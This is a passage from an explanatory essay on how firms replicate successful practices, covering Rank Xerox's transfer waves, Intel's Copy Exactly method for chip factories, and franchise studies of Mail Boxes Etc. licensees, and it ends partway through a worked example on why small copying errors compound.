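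After that failure, Carlos Camarero, who led the next initiative, asked Rank Xerox's managing director for permission to retry the second wave, but the director refused. INSEAD recounts that Camarero then visited Colombia and Dubai to see how the company's staff there sold by telephone. He brought Dubai's method to Europe as Telesales, and it succeeded within a year. INSEAD's *Rank Xerox (C)* (2004) credits this partly to the technology and the complete package the company offered. It also mentions that salespeople accepted computers and did not resist the extra control the system might give managers over them. These last two reasons concern willingness more than knowledge.

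The biggest problem for the comparison is that the second wave lacked both a template and any proof that its practices worked together. The national units may have failed because they had no working example to look at, in which case a template helps units copy more accurately. Or the combination of practices may have been a bad one that would have failed anywhere, however well the units copied it. In that case, requiring a template helps because it keeps the firm from rolling out a combination that doesn't work.

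The distinction matters a great deal for a theory of copying, but a manager can reasonably ignore it, because the advice either way is to get one site working first. A cleaner test would take a practice that already worked well, let some randomly chosen units visit the site that used it, and give the others only a written description.

### A template also persuades

Watching a practice at work can persuade people as well as inform them. In *Overcoming stickiness*, an earlier report on the Rank Xerox waves, Szulanski and Jensen (2004) found that the template had a persuasive role that the original theory of replication had not described. When people say that something cannot be done, the firm can take them to a place where someone is doing it. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines*, Jensen found that firms' methods for transferring practices work mainly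 as a reference and as persuasion, and that the effect of each depends on the stage at which the firm uses it.

This makes it harder to use Rank Xerox as evidence in the argument about motivation. A template both reduces causal ambiguity and wins over sceptics, and both effects may have contributed to the success of the first and third waves. Support from senior managers does not guarantee support lower down. Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge that people may feign enthusiasm for a project until management's attention moves elsewhere. *The Art of Piloting New Initiatives*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that if a pilot fails to impress managers in other countries, they are likely to adopt the practice in name only, and that after a terrible pilot they may refuse to start.

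Baden-Fuller and Winter (2005), in *Replicating Organizational Knowledge*, used two long-running case studies to argue that an organisation can sometimes replicate a practice by following principles, without referring to a working example, or template. Winter and Nelson had themselves introduced the idea of the template. Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson, in *Principles or templates?*, compared the two approaches in 237 international consulting projects. Projects that drew on templates were more cost-effective, while those that drew on principles responded better to the customer. The templates in that study were written knowledge rather than sites that anyone could visit, so it is weak evidence about Rank Xerox. But the results suggest that the better method depends on which result the firm wants to reproduce.

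Even a good template takes up managers' attention. *Replication using templates*, a study of a Fortune 100 retail chain, found that managers implementing a new practice had to balance learning from the template against learning from their own experience with the practice.

### When to bring people together

A firm also has to decide when the two units should have their closest contact. In *Overcoming Stickiness*, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen (2016) studied 2,711 uses of transfer methods in 116 transfers and rated how much opportunity each method gave people to exchange tacit knowledge. Working side by side during a visit would presumably offer far more than a posted manual. The paper calls a transfer "front-loaded" if this opportunity was greater during initiation, before the decision to go ahead, and "back-loaded" if it was greater during implementation.

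Front-loading was associated with easier transfers when causal ambiguity was high. This makes sense, because if nobody can write down why a practice works, the recipient needs to see a lot of it before judging what it is taking on. But front-loading was associated with harder transfers when the source and the recipient had an arduous relationship. Such early contact requires a lot of patience from both sides, and two units that dislike dealing with each other may not have that patience until the firm has committed to the transfer.

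These results are probably not independent of the 1996 survey. The 116 transfers involved 37 practices in eight companies, close to the survey's 122 transfers of 38 practices, also in eight companies. Jensen and Szulanski also analysed 122 transfers in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, which found that adapting a practice made it harder to move across borders. The later studies address new questions, but if they use the same transfers, then, as in the original survey, the companies were keen and few transfers failed outright.

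The findings on timing also don't settle what a firm should do in one common case, where its best site can't explain its own success and is on bad terms with the sites that need to learn from it. The unexplained success is a reason to bring people together early, but the bad relationship is a reason to wait.

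## How did Intel copy its chip factories, and did it work?

When nobody can say why a site does well, a firm can copy everything about it, including details that probably don't matter. Intel began doing this with its chip factories in the late 1980s and called the method Copy Exactly.

### Yields that fell on arrival

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. Its yield is the percentage of chips that work. In the 1980s and 1990s, chipmakers named each generation of manufacturing process after the size of its smallest features. Intel moved from a 1.0 micron process to 0.8 and then 0.5 (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre).

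Intel developed each new process at one plant and then transferred it to others. The receiving plant could choose its own equipment and techniques as long as its output matched a list of physical and electrical measurements, according to *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), an MIT thesis based on work inside Intel. Engineers treated the transfer as a chance to fix the process's shortcomings.

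Yield usually dropped at the new fab, then recovered slowly. Intel's staff called this curve the "Intel U". Chris McDonald, an Intel manager, described one bad case in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy Exactly! Technology Transfer Method* (1998), published in the company's own *Intel Technology Journal*. At the 0.8-micron generation, a new fab started up three months late and took about a year to match the original fab's yields. Intel replaced each process after only two to two and a half years, so a year was a large part of its useful life.

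In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, another Intel paper, Gasser (1998) blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at 1 micron. This problem differs from the ones that dominated Szulanski's survey. The engineers at the receiving fabs had plenty of skill and motivation, but used them to change the process before they had it working.

### Barrett's 22 votes

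Japanese rivals made chips more cheaply and with higher yields than Intel, which lost $200 million in 1986, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's manufacturing. Craig Barrett, a former materials scientist at Stanford, had taken charge of all of Intel's chip factories in January 1985.

In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Barrett recalled that Intel had about six large plants, each under the absolute rule of its manager. The plants nominally ran the same technology, but their machines and recipes differed, so it was almost impossible to move a product from one to another. He called a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every factory would now look the same and run the same recipe. When one asked whether they could vote on it, Barrett replied, "Yes, we're going to vote but I have 22 votes."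 He called the approach "the McDonald's way", because the chain's fries taste the same everywhere.

Intel also changed what it copied by turning a closed fab in Oregon into a development plant, which would run each new process at large scale until yields were high before handing it over. For the process that made the 486 processor, Intel built Fab 9 in Chandler, Arizona, as a copy of the Oregon plant. Lécuyer recounts that Fab 9 had the same machines with the same options, the same dimensions and the same length of connection for every water pipe. It also had the same safety rules, and differed only in its workforce.

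Accounts differ slightly on when this started. Lécuyer dates the copying of whole plants to the late 1980s, while *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) dates the method to about 1991 and calls the 1.0-micron generation the last without it. That is hard to reconcile with McDonald's story about 0.8 micron unless Intel adopted the method gradually, which seems likely.

### What counts as a match

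McDonald's rule was that a fab must copy everything that might affect the process or how people run it. A fab could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. This puts the burden of proof on the engineer who wants to change something. Engineers can copy the length of a pipe without first showing that it matters, which helps when causal ambiguity is high.

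Fong's reasoning for the rule is that identical systems with identical inputs will produce identical outputs. The old method relied on different systems with different inputs producing matching outputs, which is possible but becomes less likely as the number of inputs and interactions grows.

Engineers checked the match at four levels. They first compared physical inputs, such as the machines and their supplies, and then the results of each process step. Next, they compared the results of each module, a group of steps that together build one part of the chip. Finally, they compared the finished product and its yield.

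Wafers vary even within one fab, so no two fabs will produce exactly the same measurements. Intel therefore used statistical tests to judge whether a difference between two fabs was larger than chance would explain. WikiChip's *Copy Exactly! (CE!)* describes the aim as "statistically similar outputs", so "exactly" applies more to a fab's inputs than to its outputs. Passing a test doesn't prove that two fabs are the same, because a test on a few wafers can easily miss a small difference.

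If a result at the new fab didn't match the original fab's, Copy Exactly required engineers to find the difference in the inputs and remove it, not compensate for it with another adjustment. For example, if a layer of material came out too thick, they were not allowed to just run that step for less time. That would correct the thickness but leave the cause in place, and the cause might also affect something nobody measured, such as how evenly the layer formed.

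McDonald illustrates the benefit with a fault in the metal lines, the tiny wires that connect a chip's transistors. Engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe, the set of instructions for a machine. The fabs were supposed to have the same recipes, so any difference could be the cause. Under the old method, the recipes would have differed in many places on purpose, and a mistyped entry would have looked like another local choice. The logic is sound, though this is a single case picked by an advocate of the method.

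### Seventy-five proposals a week

Two fabs that match when they open can still become different over time, so Intel stopped letting factory managers change the process on their own. Engineers had to submit each change to a company-wide board, and if the board approved it, all the fabs made the change at the same time and in the same way. Teams of development and production engineers also audited the fabs, listed any differences and proposed how to remove them.

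Fong followed one proposal through this system, concerning furnaces with a rack that could hold the next batch of wafers while the current one was processing. The furnace could start the next batch immediately or wait until someone had measured the previous one. Starting immediately was faster, but it would ruin two batches instead of one if the furnace had drifted out of specification.

The proposal went first to a team with at least one engineer from each fab. The development fab preferred the faster option, and Intel had assumed it in its capacity plans. The other fabs thought it was too risky, and at least one of them had little to gain, so the team chose to wait for the measurements.

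A member of the company-wide board then asked whether wafers picked up more dust in the rack than in their usual boxes. Intel had used the racks for two generations, but none of the earlier proposals contained data on this. Fong's team ran an experiment and found that wafers in the rack collected more particles, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone else worried that heat from the furnace might make oxide grow on the waiting wafers. A second experiment, with 13 wafers in the rack and 12 in a box, found no growth. The board approved the change in a five-minute slot.

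This was only a change to a work rule, so it took a shorter route than most process changes would. Intel's committees were reviewing more than 75 such papers a week. Fong thought the system was thorough but conservative. He also noticed that engineers couldn't search the archive by computer, so he couldn't tell whether someone had already done the particle test. If someone had, Intel could have made the change a week earlier.

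The caution makes sense, however, because when all the fabs make each change together, a bad change harms all of them and leaves none on the old process for comparison.

### Did it work?

McDonald reported that transfers went far better at the 0.5- and 0.25-micron generations, when new fabs matched the development plant's yields without the long dip seen in earlier transfers. Gasser reported higher output at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 micron. Terwiesch and Xu compared the 1.0- and 0.5-micron ramps and found that yields dropped after the transfer at 1.0 micron but continued along the development plant's curve at 0.5. Lécuyer writes that new plants now matched the development plant almost at once, which had previously taken two years.

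These accounts are not fully independent of Intel or of one another. McDonald and Gasser both worked for Intel, the Intel Foundation helped fund Terwiesch and Xu, and Lécuyer relies partly on McDonald's article and on interviews with Barrett and his colleagues. McDonald also rescaled the yields in his charts, so readers can see the shape of each curve but not how high the yields were.

The bigger problem is that this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. According to Lécuyer, average yields rose from roughly 50 per cent in 1985 to more than 80 per cent in 1992, and the share of time that machines were in use rose from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. But in the same years Barrett also closed the oldest plants, cleaned up the rest, automated them, bought more reliable machines and trained all the engineers in statistical process control.

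Most of those reforms would raise yields everywhere, so they don't obviously explain why the gap between the development plant and the new fabs closed. The new development plants might explain it. Before Intel had them, its engineers had often transferred processes that weren't ready for production. A process that already runs well at large scale should be easier to move, even if the receiving fab copies it only roughly.

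Japanese chipmakers are evidence against the strong claim that high yields require exact copying. Their average yield was about 75 per cent in 1986, and they increased production at least as fast as Intel later did, even though each of their plants had its own manufacturing processes. Intel probably solved its transfer problem largely by banning changes during the transfer, but the evidence doesn't show how much the matching pipes helped.

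Copy Exactly also had a commercial benefit that didn't depend on higher yields. Large customers usually wanted a second company to make any chip they relied on, in case the first couldn't deliver. Barrett argued that identical Intel fabs were a better backup than any outside firm, according to a summary of an interview with him in TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*. This helped Intel remain the only maker of its processors.

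### What Intel gave up

Production engineers hated the method at first, and some resigned. They had taken pride in raising yields, but Intel now judged them on how well they reproduced someone else's process. Years later, Barrett said the method still drove many of his staff nuts, because they thought they should be free to adjust their own plant.

They had a point, since Fong writes that under the old system, yields at a new fab eventually matched or exceeded those at the development plant. Some of the local changes may therefore have been improvements, even if they came too late to be worth the disruption. Copy Exactly still allowed improvements, but an engineer with a good idea now had to persuade every other fab, and an idea that suited only one fab had little chance.

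Intel also had to buy old machines, because Copy Exactly required each fab to use the equipment on which Intel had developed the process, even when newer models were available. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment supplier who said that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Most competitors knew about Copy Exactly and chose not to adopt it. National Semiconductor, for example, centralized decisions about process changes but let its fabs keep different equipment.

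Exact copying also takes a lot of coordination. In *Application of the Copy Exact Methodology to Systems Implementation*, Gray (2001) studied the computer maker Dell as it installed the same supply-chain software in 12 factories around the world. The shared approach made the work cheaper, faster and more stable, but it required a lot of support across continents. Dell also struggled with requests to customise the software for particular sites, because even factories it had built only a few years apart sometimes had little in common. Intel had less of this trouble because it copied the surroundings as well.

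Copy Exactly makes sense only once there is a process worth copying. McDonald himself warned against using it in development, where the engineers' job is to try changes and find a better process.

### When does it pay to freeze a process?

Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model of this choice. They distinguish between learning to run the current recipe well and changing the recipe. Their analogy is a pianist, who can practise a simple piece until it sounds good or move on to a harder one and sound worse for a while. In simplified notation, a fab's knowledge of its current recipe is:

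K = K₀ + a × L − b × C

K₀ is the knowledge it starts with, L is all the effort it has put into learning so far, and C is the total amount by which it has changed the recipe. The number a measures how quickly effort turns into knowledge, and b measures how much knowledge each change makes obsolete. Yield rises with K, while the cost of making each chip, good or bad, falls with C. The cost of a working chip is therefore:

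cost per working chip = cost per chip / yield

In an invented example, a chip costs $100 to make and the yield is 80 per cent, so each working chip costs $125. A better recipe cuts the cost of making a chip to $95, but the fab has to relearn part of the process and its yield drops to 60 per cent, so each working chip now costs about $158. Once the yield is back at 80 per cent, that falls to about $119. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how long the recovery takes and how many chips the fab needs to sell in the meantime.

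In the model, the firm chooses how much to learn, change and produce at each moment to maximise its profit over the product's whole life. If the fab's knowledge of its process is below a threshold, the best policy is to make no changes and put its effort into learning. In one numerical example with low starting knowledge, the best plan was to freeze the recipe for the first two units of time and then begin changing it. With much more starting knowledge, the fab could begin making changes straight away. The freeze can be worthwhile even if changes cost nothing to make, because they still reduce yield.

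A freeze is more attractive when the process is hard to learn, when small changes disrupt it badly, when demand rises steeply, and when the product has a short life. The model implies that shorter product lives strengthen the case for Copy Exactly, because early sales then make up more of the total and a dip in yield costs more. Some suppliers and industry observers had argued the opposite, that shorter product lives were making it outdated.

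The answer is different for a pilot plant, where only the quality of the process on launch day matters, not the yields before then. Terwiesch and Xu found that such a plant should usually learn and change the recipe at a steady rate throughout, which supports McDonald's warning about development.

Terwiesch and Xu's model has only one factory, so it explains why a firm would freeze its recipe better than why it would copy that recipe across factories. A firm could freeze six factories on six different recipes. Terwiesch and Xu acknowledge this limit and expect that a firm with several plants has further reasons to copy exactly. They also designed the model to account for what Intel was already doing, so its agreement with Intel's practice isn't an independent test.

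### Chip factories in 2025 and 2026

Intel still develops its processes in Oregon and then moves them elsewhere. It did pilot runs of its 18A process in Oregon before starting mass production at Fab 52 in Arizona, according to All About Industries' *Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona Starts 18A Mass Production*. It is less clear how strictly Intel still applies the old rules.

Yields were still climbing well after the move. In May 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said they were improving by 7 to 8 per cent a month, and part of Fab 52 was idle (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). By July Intel had reportedly fixed a problem with yields varying from wafer to wafer, and production was reportedly up to 15,000 wafers a month at both 18A sites (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). Yields had reached 70 per cent by November (Shilov, 2026, *Intel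 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Intel expected them to reach world-class levels in early 2027, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

None of these figures separates Arizona from Oregon, so they don't measure how good the copy is. Fab 52 might match the Oregon plant perfectly and still have had low yields because the process itself was immature. Barrett's development plants were meant to prevent this by keeping a process until its yields were high. With 18A, Intel evidently began mass production before yields were high.

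TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, has compared its sites more directly. Its first American venture, WaferTech, went badly. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs A Success*, operations took four years to settle down, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan on identical products. The lower margins don't necessarily mean WaferTech was a poor copy, since even a perfect copy would earn less where costs are higher.

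TSMC's newer site in Arizona started much better. In October 2024 the president of TSMC's American business said that the site's yield was 4 per cent better than at comparable sites in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. This was an early result, as the fab had begun making engineering wafers only that April, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). TSMC also had an interest in good news while it waited for $6.6 billion in American government grants. On the company's first earnings call of 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said only that key metrics in Arizona were approaching Taiwan's level, according to Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. The two statements may be about different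 measures, but they suggest that a new chip factory on another continent can now get close to the original within about two years.

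## Do franchise outlets do better when they follow the template?

Intel could order its factories to match because it owned them and employed the people who ran them. A franchisor has less authority. It sells other people the right to open an outlet under its name, and they agree to run it the franchisor's way. These franchisees invest their own money, pay an initial fee and a continuing royalty, and keep the remaining profit. A big chain has thousands of outlets based on one template, and some follow it more closely than others. Researchers can use those differences to test whether closer copies do better.

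### How a chain keeps its outlets alike

*Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* found that rapid openings at one chain were associated with less discipline at its existing outlets. The chain sells services such as photocopying, shipping and mailbox rental to individuals and small offices, and it owns none of its American outlets. An earlier draft of the study, *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (Ringov, 2022), puts the whole chain's sales in 2000 at $1.5 billion.

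New franchisees had to spend two weeks at headquarters. Half of that was hands-on training at a pilot outlet, so they practiced the template in a running business before opening their own. They also signed a ten-year contract that required them to offer 13 products and services. Franchisors usually put much of the routine in writing too. For example, Friesl and Larty's *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* describes a British franchise that sells marketing products and gives every franchisee comprehensive operations manuals.

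The American chain could end the contract if an outlet broke the rules, but such terms are notoriously hard to enforce in court. It could also refuse to renew, but for most owners renewal was years away. The chain relied mainly on its 72 area offices, which regularly visited the outlets and checked what they were doing. These offices were independent businesses, like the outlets. They received a fixed share of the initial fees and royalties from their area, so they earned money both from opening new outlets and from keeping old ones in business.

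An owner can have selfish reasons to deviate from the template. An owner who skimps on quality keeps all the savings, while other outlets bear part of the damage to the brand. Royalties are also usually a share of sales, so a product that sells well but earns the outlet no profit benefits only the franchisor. Other deviations are well meant. An owner who serves local customers every day may reasonably think that headquarters doesn't understand those customers.

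Some franchisors own some of their outlets and franchise the rest. Silkoset and Kidwell (2016), in *Differential Effects of Plural Ownership and Governance Mechanisms in Limiting Shirkers*, found that this mixed ownership can limit shirking and free riding. The business-services chain owned no outlets in the United States, so it lacked that option there.

Even so, its outlets mostly complied. In an average month, an outlet lacked about one of the 13 required products. Of the 2,444 outlets, 2,014 had offered the full set at some point, so inability wasn't the main reason for the gaps. Supervision probably helped keep outlets compliant. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* cites earlier work by Knott, who found that outlets followed a franchise's routines less closely after leaving it to operate independently.

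But it is unclear how much supervision mattered inside the chain. In the study's main estimate, an area office that opened ten more outlets in a month had only about 0.05 more missing products at each existing outlet. A statistical method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a much larger figure, about 0.9. Area offices opened less than one outlet a month on average, so ten would have been very unusual.

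### Which outlets closed

Nelson's co-author Sidney Winter later worked with Szulanski and colleagues to test whether franchise outlets that departed from the template were less likely to survive (*Reproducing Knowledge*, 2012). The figures below come from the version they presented in 2007, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*. The two studies almost certainly cover the same chain, because they share authors and examine the same lines of business in the same years.

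The 2007 version followed nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. The 111 that closed during that time had lasted 3.4 years on average, and none had lasted more than seven.

Headquarters recommended a mix of 12 standard products (the later study counts 13) and specified what share of sales each should bring in, from 36 per cent for the top product to 2 per cent for the smallest. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales were from this mix and how much of its revenue came from products that weren't on the list.

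An outlet had about twice the risk of closing if its mix was one standard deviation further from the recommended one, or if its share of sales from non-standard products was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely outlets typically differ. The published paper evidently had a similar finding, since *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* cites it as evidence that lapses substantially increase the likelihood of failure.

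Only about 4.5 per cent of the outlets closed. Doubling that risk gives roughly 9 per cent, so most outlets with an unusual mix would still have stayed open. Closures understate failure, however, because an owner in trouble may sell the outlet instead of closing it.

The proposed explanation is that a new product changes more than the shelf it sits on. The outlet may have to recruit different people or train them differently, and the owner may disturb something important without knowing it. (Formal models of copying errors examine when such small changes do large harm.)

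### Trouble may come before the change

An outlet that is already failing may change what it sells to try to save itself. The change would then be a symptom of the trouble, and preventing it would not have kept the outlet open.

An outlet's mix can also move away from the standard even if its owner changes nothing. Suppose an outlet sells $30,000 a month, 36 per cent of it from the top product and 10 per cent from non-standard goods. A competitor opens next door and halves the sales of the top product. Total sales fall to $24,600, the top product's share falls to 22 per cent, and the non-standard share rises to 12 per cent. By both measures, the outlet is now further from the template.

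MIT Sloan Management Review reports that outlets with an unusual mix also tended to sell non-standard products, and interprets this as a sign that their owners had deliberately departed from the template. That may be right, but the two measures are also correlated in the invented example.

The researchers adjusted for each outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors, so the doubled risk isn't just the result of comparing thriving outlets with shrinking ones. A sudden loss of customers like the one in the example should also show up in the growth figures. The adjustment may even hide some of the harm. If badly chosen products reduce an outlet's sales enough to force it to close, comparing outlets with equal sales misses that harm.

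Problems that don't show up in sales are harder to rule out. The researchers had no detailed cost figures, so they couldn't see a rent increase or a shrinking profit margin. An owner would notice either one right away and might add new products in response.

*Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* has some indirect evidence on this point, because it compares each outlet with itself over time. In months when an outlet's sales were $10,000 lower (about a third of the average), it lacked only about 0.03 more of the required products. So poor sales alone don't seem to have made owners drop much of the list, at least not in the same month. But an owner who needs money is probably more tempted to add something that isn't on the list than to drop something that is.

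Differences between owners are another possible explanation. A capable and conscientious owner may follow the training closely and also be good at hiring, bookkeeping and dealing with customers. That owner's outlet would be more likely to survive even if the recommended mix had no special value. Controlling for sales and growth removes some of this difference but not all. Outlets that changed hands were more likely to survive, which fits the idea that the owner matters. However, buyers also tend to avoid hopeless businesses.

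The chain might also have caused some closures by punishing outlets that disobeyed. It can't have done so by refusing to renew their contracts, because the contracts ran for ten years and no failed outlet lasted more than seven. It could have ended contracts early, but that was difficult. It's more plausible that an area office gave less help to owners who ignored its advice.

### Lower sales and unknown profits

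*Dual Demands* also estimates that outlets lacking at least one required product had 5.5 per cent lower sales on average. An executive at the chain said that some outlets underperformed because they weren't following the recommended approach.

But an outlet that stops selling a product loses that product's sales, even if nothing else gets worse. In the mix from the 2007 study, the ten products between the largest and the smallest were each supposed to bring in about 6 per cent of sales, so losing one of them would account for the whole 5.5 per cent. The figure is therefore weak evidence that incomplete copying damages the rest of the outlet.

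None of this shows whether owners who deviated made less money. Dropping a product that took up a lot of staff time could reduce sales but raise profit. Experimenting with new products might make an outlet more likely to fail but also more likely to be unusually profitable, and a study of closures would detect only the failures.

A chain could answer much of this by exempting some randomly chosen outlets from a few requirements and comparing their profits with those of the other outlets. Few franchisors would want to try it, because they have promised customers the same service everywhere.

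### A plan with 335 steps

*Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) studied a different routine, that of building a franchise network in a new country. Mail Boxes Etc. sold the right to build each network to a "master licensee", who then recruited the owners of individual stores. The study covered 23 countries.

According to *When innovation hurts*, a press release from Jensen's university, BYU, each master licensee received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. The average licensee followed about half of them. Franchisors usually supervise master licensees less closely than store owners, which may be why adherence was so low. The looser supervision also gave the researchers a wide range of adherence to compare.

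Licensees who followed the plan more exactly in the first year had faster-growing networks for several years afterwards. Following another 10 per cent of the plan, or about 33 steps, was associated with 20 more stores over eight years. Following the whole plan instead of half of it was associated with 163 more.

These two figures don't lie on a straight line. At 20 stores for every 10 per cent, the missing half of the plan would be worth only 100 stores. They do fit a curve on which each extra 10 per cent of the plan multiplies the size of the network by the same amount:

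stores after eight years = S × gⁿ

S is the size of an average licensee's network, g is the multiplier, and n is the number of extra tenths of the plan that the licensee follows. With S at about 81 and g at about 1.25, one extra tenth adds 20 stores and five add 163:

| Share of the plan followed | Stores after eight years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81 |
| 60% | 101 |
| 70% | 126 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 90% | 196 |
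| 100% | 244 |

Researchers often use models of this kind for growth, so the two figures can both be right, but other curves would fit them too. Licensees followed about half the steps on average, so it seems likely that few came close to following all of them. If so, the estimate for full adherence depends heavily on the shape of the curve. According to the table, a network that followed the whole plan would be three times the size of an average one after eight years, which means it would have grown about 15 per cent a year faster.

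Some of that difference probably has other causes. A licensee in a country that resembles the United States would find more of the steps practical, and might well have built a large network without them. Reverse causation is also possible. If a licensee can't find anyone to buy a franchise in the first few months, some later steps may become impossible or pointless. The researchers reduced this problem by relating adherence in the first year to growth in later years, but a bad start can reduce both.

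The number of stores is also a better measure for the franchisor, which collects fees from them, than for the people who bought the stores, because it doesn't show whether they made a profit.

According to BYU, the benefit of early copying faded after eight years, by which time adapting to the local market mattered more. The licensees may have outgrown the plan, which was for starting a network rather than running a mature one. Or successful networks may have filled most of the good locations, which would have slowed their growth however useful the plan was.

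The unnamed American chain may also be Mail Boxes Etc., since it rented out mailboxes and offered shipping. If so, the studies of outlets and master licensees all cover one company, whose template was unusually well tested. A chain with a worse template might get the opposite result.

### Austria and Canada

The Austrian licensee thought his market was too different from the American one for the plan to work unchanged, so he looked for better-educated and more sophisticated franchisees who could innovate in their own stores. They expected a higher return on their investment than his version of the business provided. He was left with fewer potential franchisees, and the network grew more slowly.

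His mistake, if it was one, shows how changing one part of a business can affect a distant part. He changed the kind of person he recruited, and this changed how profitable a store had to be. Jensen thought that every step in the plan had a reason but that nobody knew for sure which steps were important.

The Canadian licensee also doubted that the American model was best for his country, but he copied it exactly. He started to adapt it only after about four years, when he felt he understood why it worked. By the time of the study, Canada had the company's second-largest network.

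The contrast is suggestive, but the two countries differ in too many ways for it to be conclusive. Canada has several times Austria's population and is much more like the United States, so the plan was more likely to work there. The researchers also chose the two cases to illustrate their conclusion. The Canadian licensee eventually changed the model, which makes Canada at least as good an example of successful adaptation as of successful copying.

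The two licensees differed most clearly in when they made changes. *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2006) describes a traditional view of moving a practice abroad, which presumes that people can modify it and then get it running well without consulting a working example. The Austrian licensee acted on that assumption. The Canadian had a working network of his own before he changed anything, so if a change went wrong, he could compare the results with what he had before.

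The right changes may depend on the practice as well as the country. *Adaptation of Know-how for Cross-border Transfer* (Szulanski, Jensen and Lee, 2003) examined both by following the transfer of American franchising know-how to Israel for five years. The study avoids the problem of comparing Austria with Canada because its earlier and later results come from the same market, but it can't show how another licensee would have done in Israel.

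### When local initiative helps

Some research is more favourable to owners who make changes. In his thesis, Jensen found that units that moderately adapted a standard business model tended to perform better than those that adapted it very little or a lot. However, he found that any adaptation early or late in a unit's life was harmful.

This can be reconciled with the study of closures. The outlets in that study were mostly young, and the average one was in the data for only about five years, so early changes would make up much of the deviation. The harm from late changes is harder to reconcile with the finding that local adaptation matters more after eight years. The discrepancy may arise because the thesis covers individual units, while that finding covers national networks. Old outlets might also tend to make changes once they are in decline, in which case reverse causation would be a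 problem here too.

In *Replication of Routines and Capabilities*, Friesl and Larty (2010) review work by Cox and Mason, who found that franchise outlets had to adapt to local conditions to compete. Franchisors tended to stop changes only when these distorted the core of the business. The business-services chain similarly required some routines and left others optional, so an outlet could follow the contract completely and still differ from its neighbours. Some of the non-standard sales in the closure study may have come from products that the chain allowed.

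Not all franchisors want exact copies either. *Replicate or adapt?*, a study of 248 American and Canadian franchisors, found that those with both company-owned and franchised outlets tend to choose franchisees who will replicate, such as people with management experience who hope to own several outlets. Franchisors that sell "turnkey" businesses, ready for a buyer to operate, look for people who are willing to experiment. A chain that chooses owners who will replicate probably has few who are good at experimenting, so local initiative may look less effective there than it would elsewhere.

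Franchisors also depend on local experiments for new ideas. The British franchise with the operations manuals, which has more than 50 outlets, officially takes franchisees' suggestions in individual meetings with the managing director and in regular sessions at quarterly meetings. Friesl and Larty interviewed 20 of its franchisees and found that some had kept working on ideas after the managing director rejected them.

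The franchisees' persistence sometimes got headquarters to reconsider. But they had spent their own time and money on their ideas and expected compensation, which made the ideas harder to introduce across the chain. They also passed ideas directly to one another, unlike the separately owned pizza stores in Pennsylvania, where researchers found no such exchange. As a result, groups of outlets began to work differently from the rest of the chain, even though the franchisees had set out to improve the template for everyone.

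## Why can small departures do harm, and when should a site adapt?

The plan that Mail Boxes Etc. gave its master licensees had 335 steps. Suppose a licensee tries to follow them all and gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of getting every step right is

0.99³³⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. If the probability for each step is 0.999, the chance rises to about 72 per cent. To have even odds of a perfect copy, the licensee could afford only about one error in 480 steps.

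This is one reason it helps to have a working original nearby. If someone checks the copy against it and corrects nine out of ten errors, the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a perfect copy rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent.

Real errors cluster. For example, a licensee who misunderstands how to recruit store owners will get several recruiting steps wrong together. For the same average number of errors per copy, clustering makes perfect copies more common but leaves the imperfect ones with more errors.

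### When one wrong step spoils others

The harm from a few copying errors depends on how much the steps rely on one another. If each step has a 0.99 chance of being copied correctly, an average copy has only three or four wrong steps. If each step added its own small amount to the result regardless of the others, that copy would lose about 1 per cent of the plan's value. If a single wrong step ruined everything, 97 copies out of 100 would fail.

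Suppose that each step works only if that step and K others are all right. If p is the probability of copying any one step correctly, the share of steps that still work is, on average:

share that works = p^(K+1)

| Other steps that each step depends on (K) | Share that works, p = 0.99 | Share that works, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 36% | 90% |
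| 334 (all of them) | 3% | 72% |

Making a tenth as many errors is almost worthless when K is 0 and very valuable when K is 100.

### A restaurant with three decisions

Interactions also make errors harder to repair. For example, the owner of a hypothetical lunch restaurant has to choose between a short and a long menu, cooking ahead and cooking to order, and counter and table service. A short menu lets the kitchen cook ahead without wasting much food, and ready food suits customers who queue at a counter. A long menu works better with cooking to order and table service.

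| Menu | Cooking | Service | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Ahead | Counter | $1,000 |
| Short | Ahead | Table | $600 |
| Short | To order | Counter | $500 |
| Long | Ahead | Counter | $450 |
| Short | To order | Table | $550 |
| Long | Ahead | Table | $400 |
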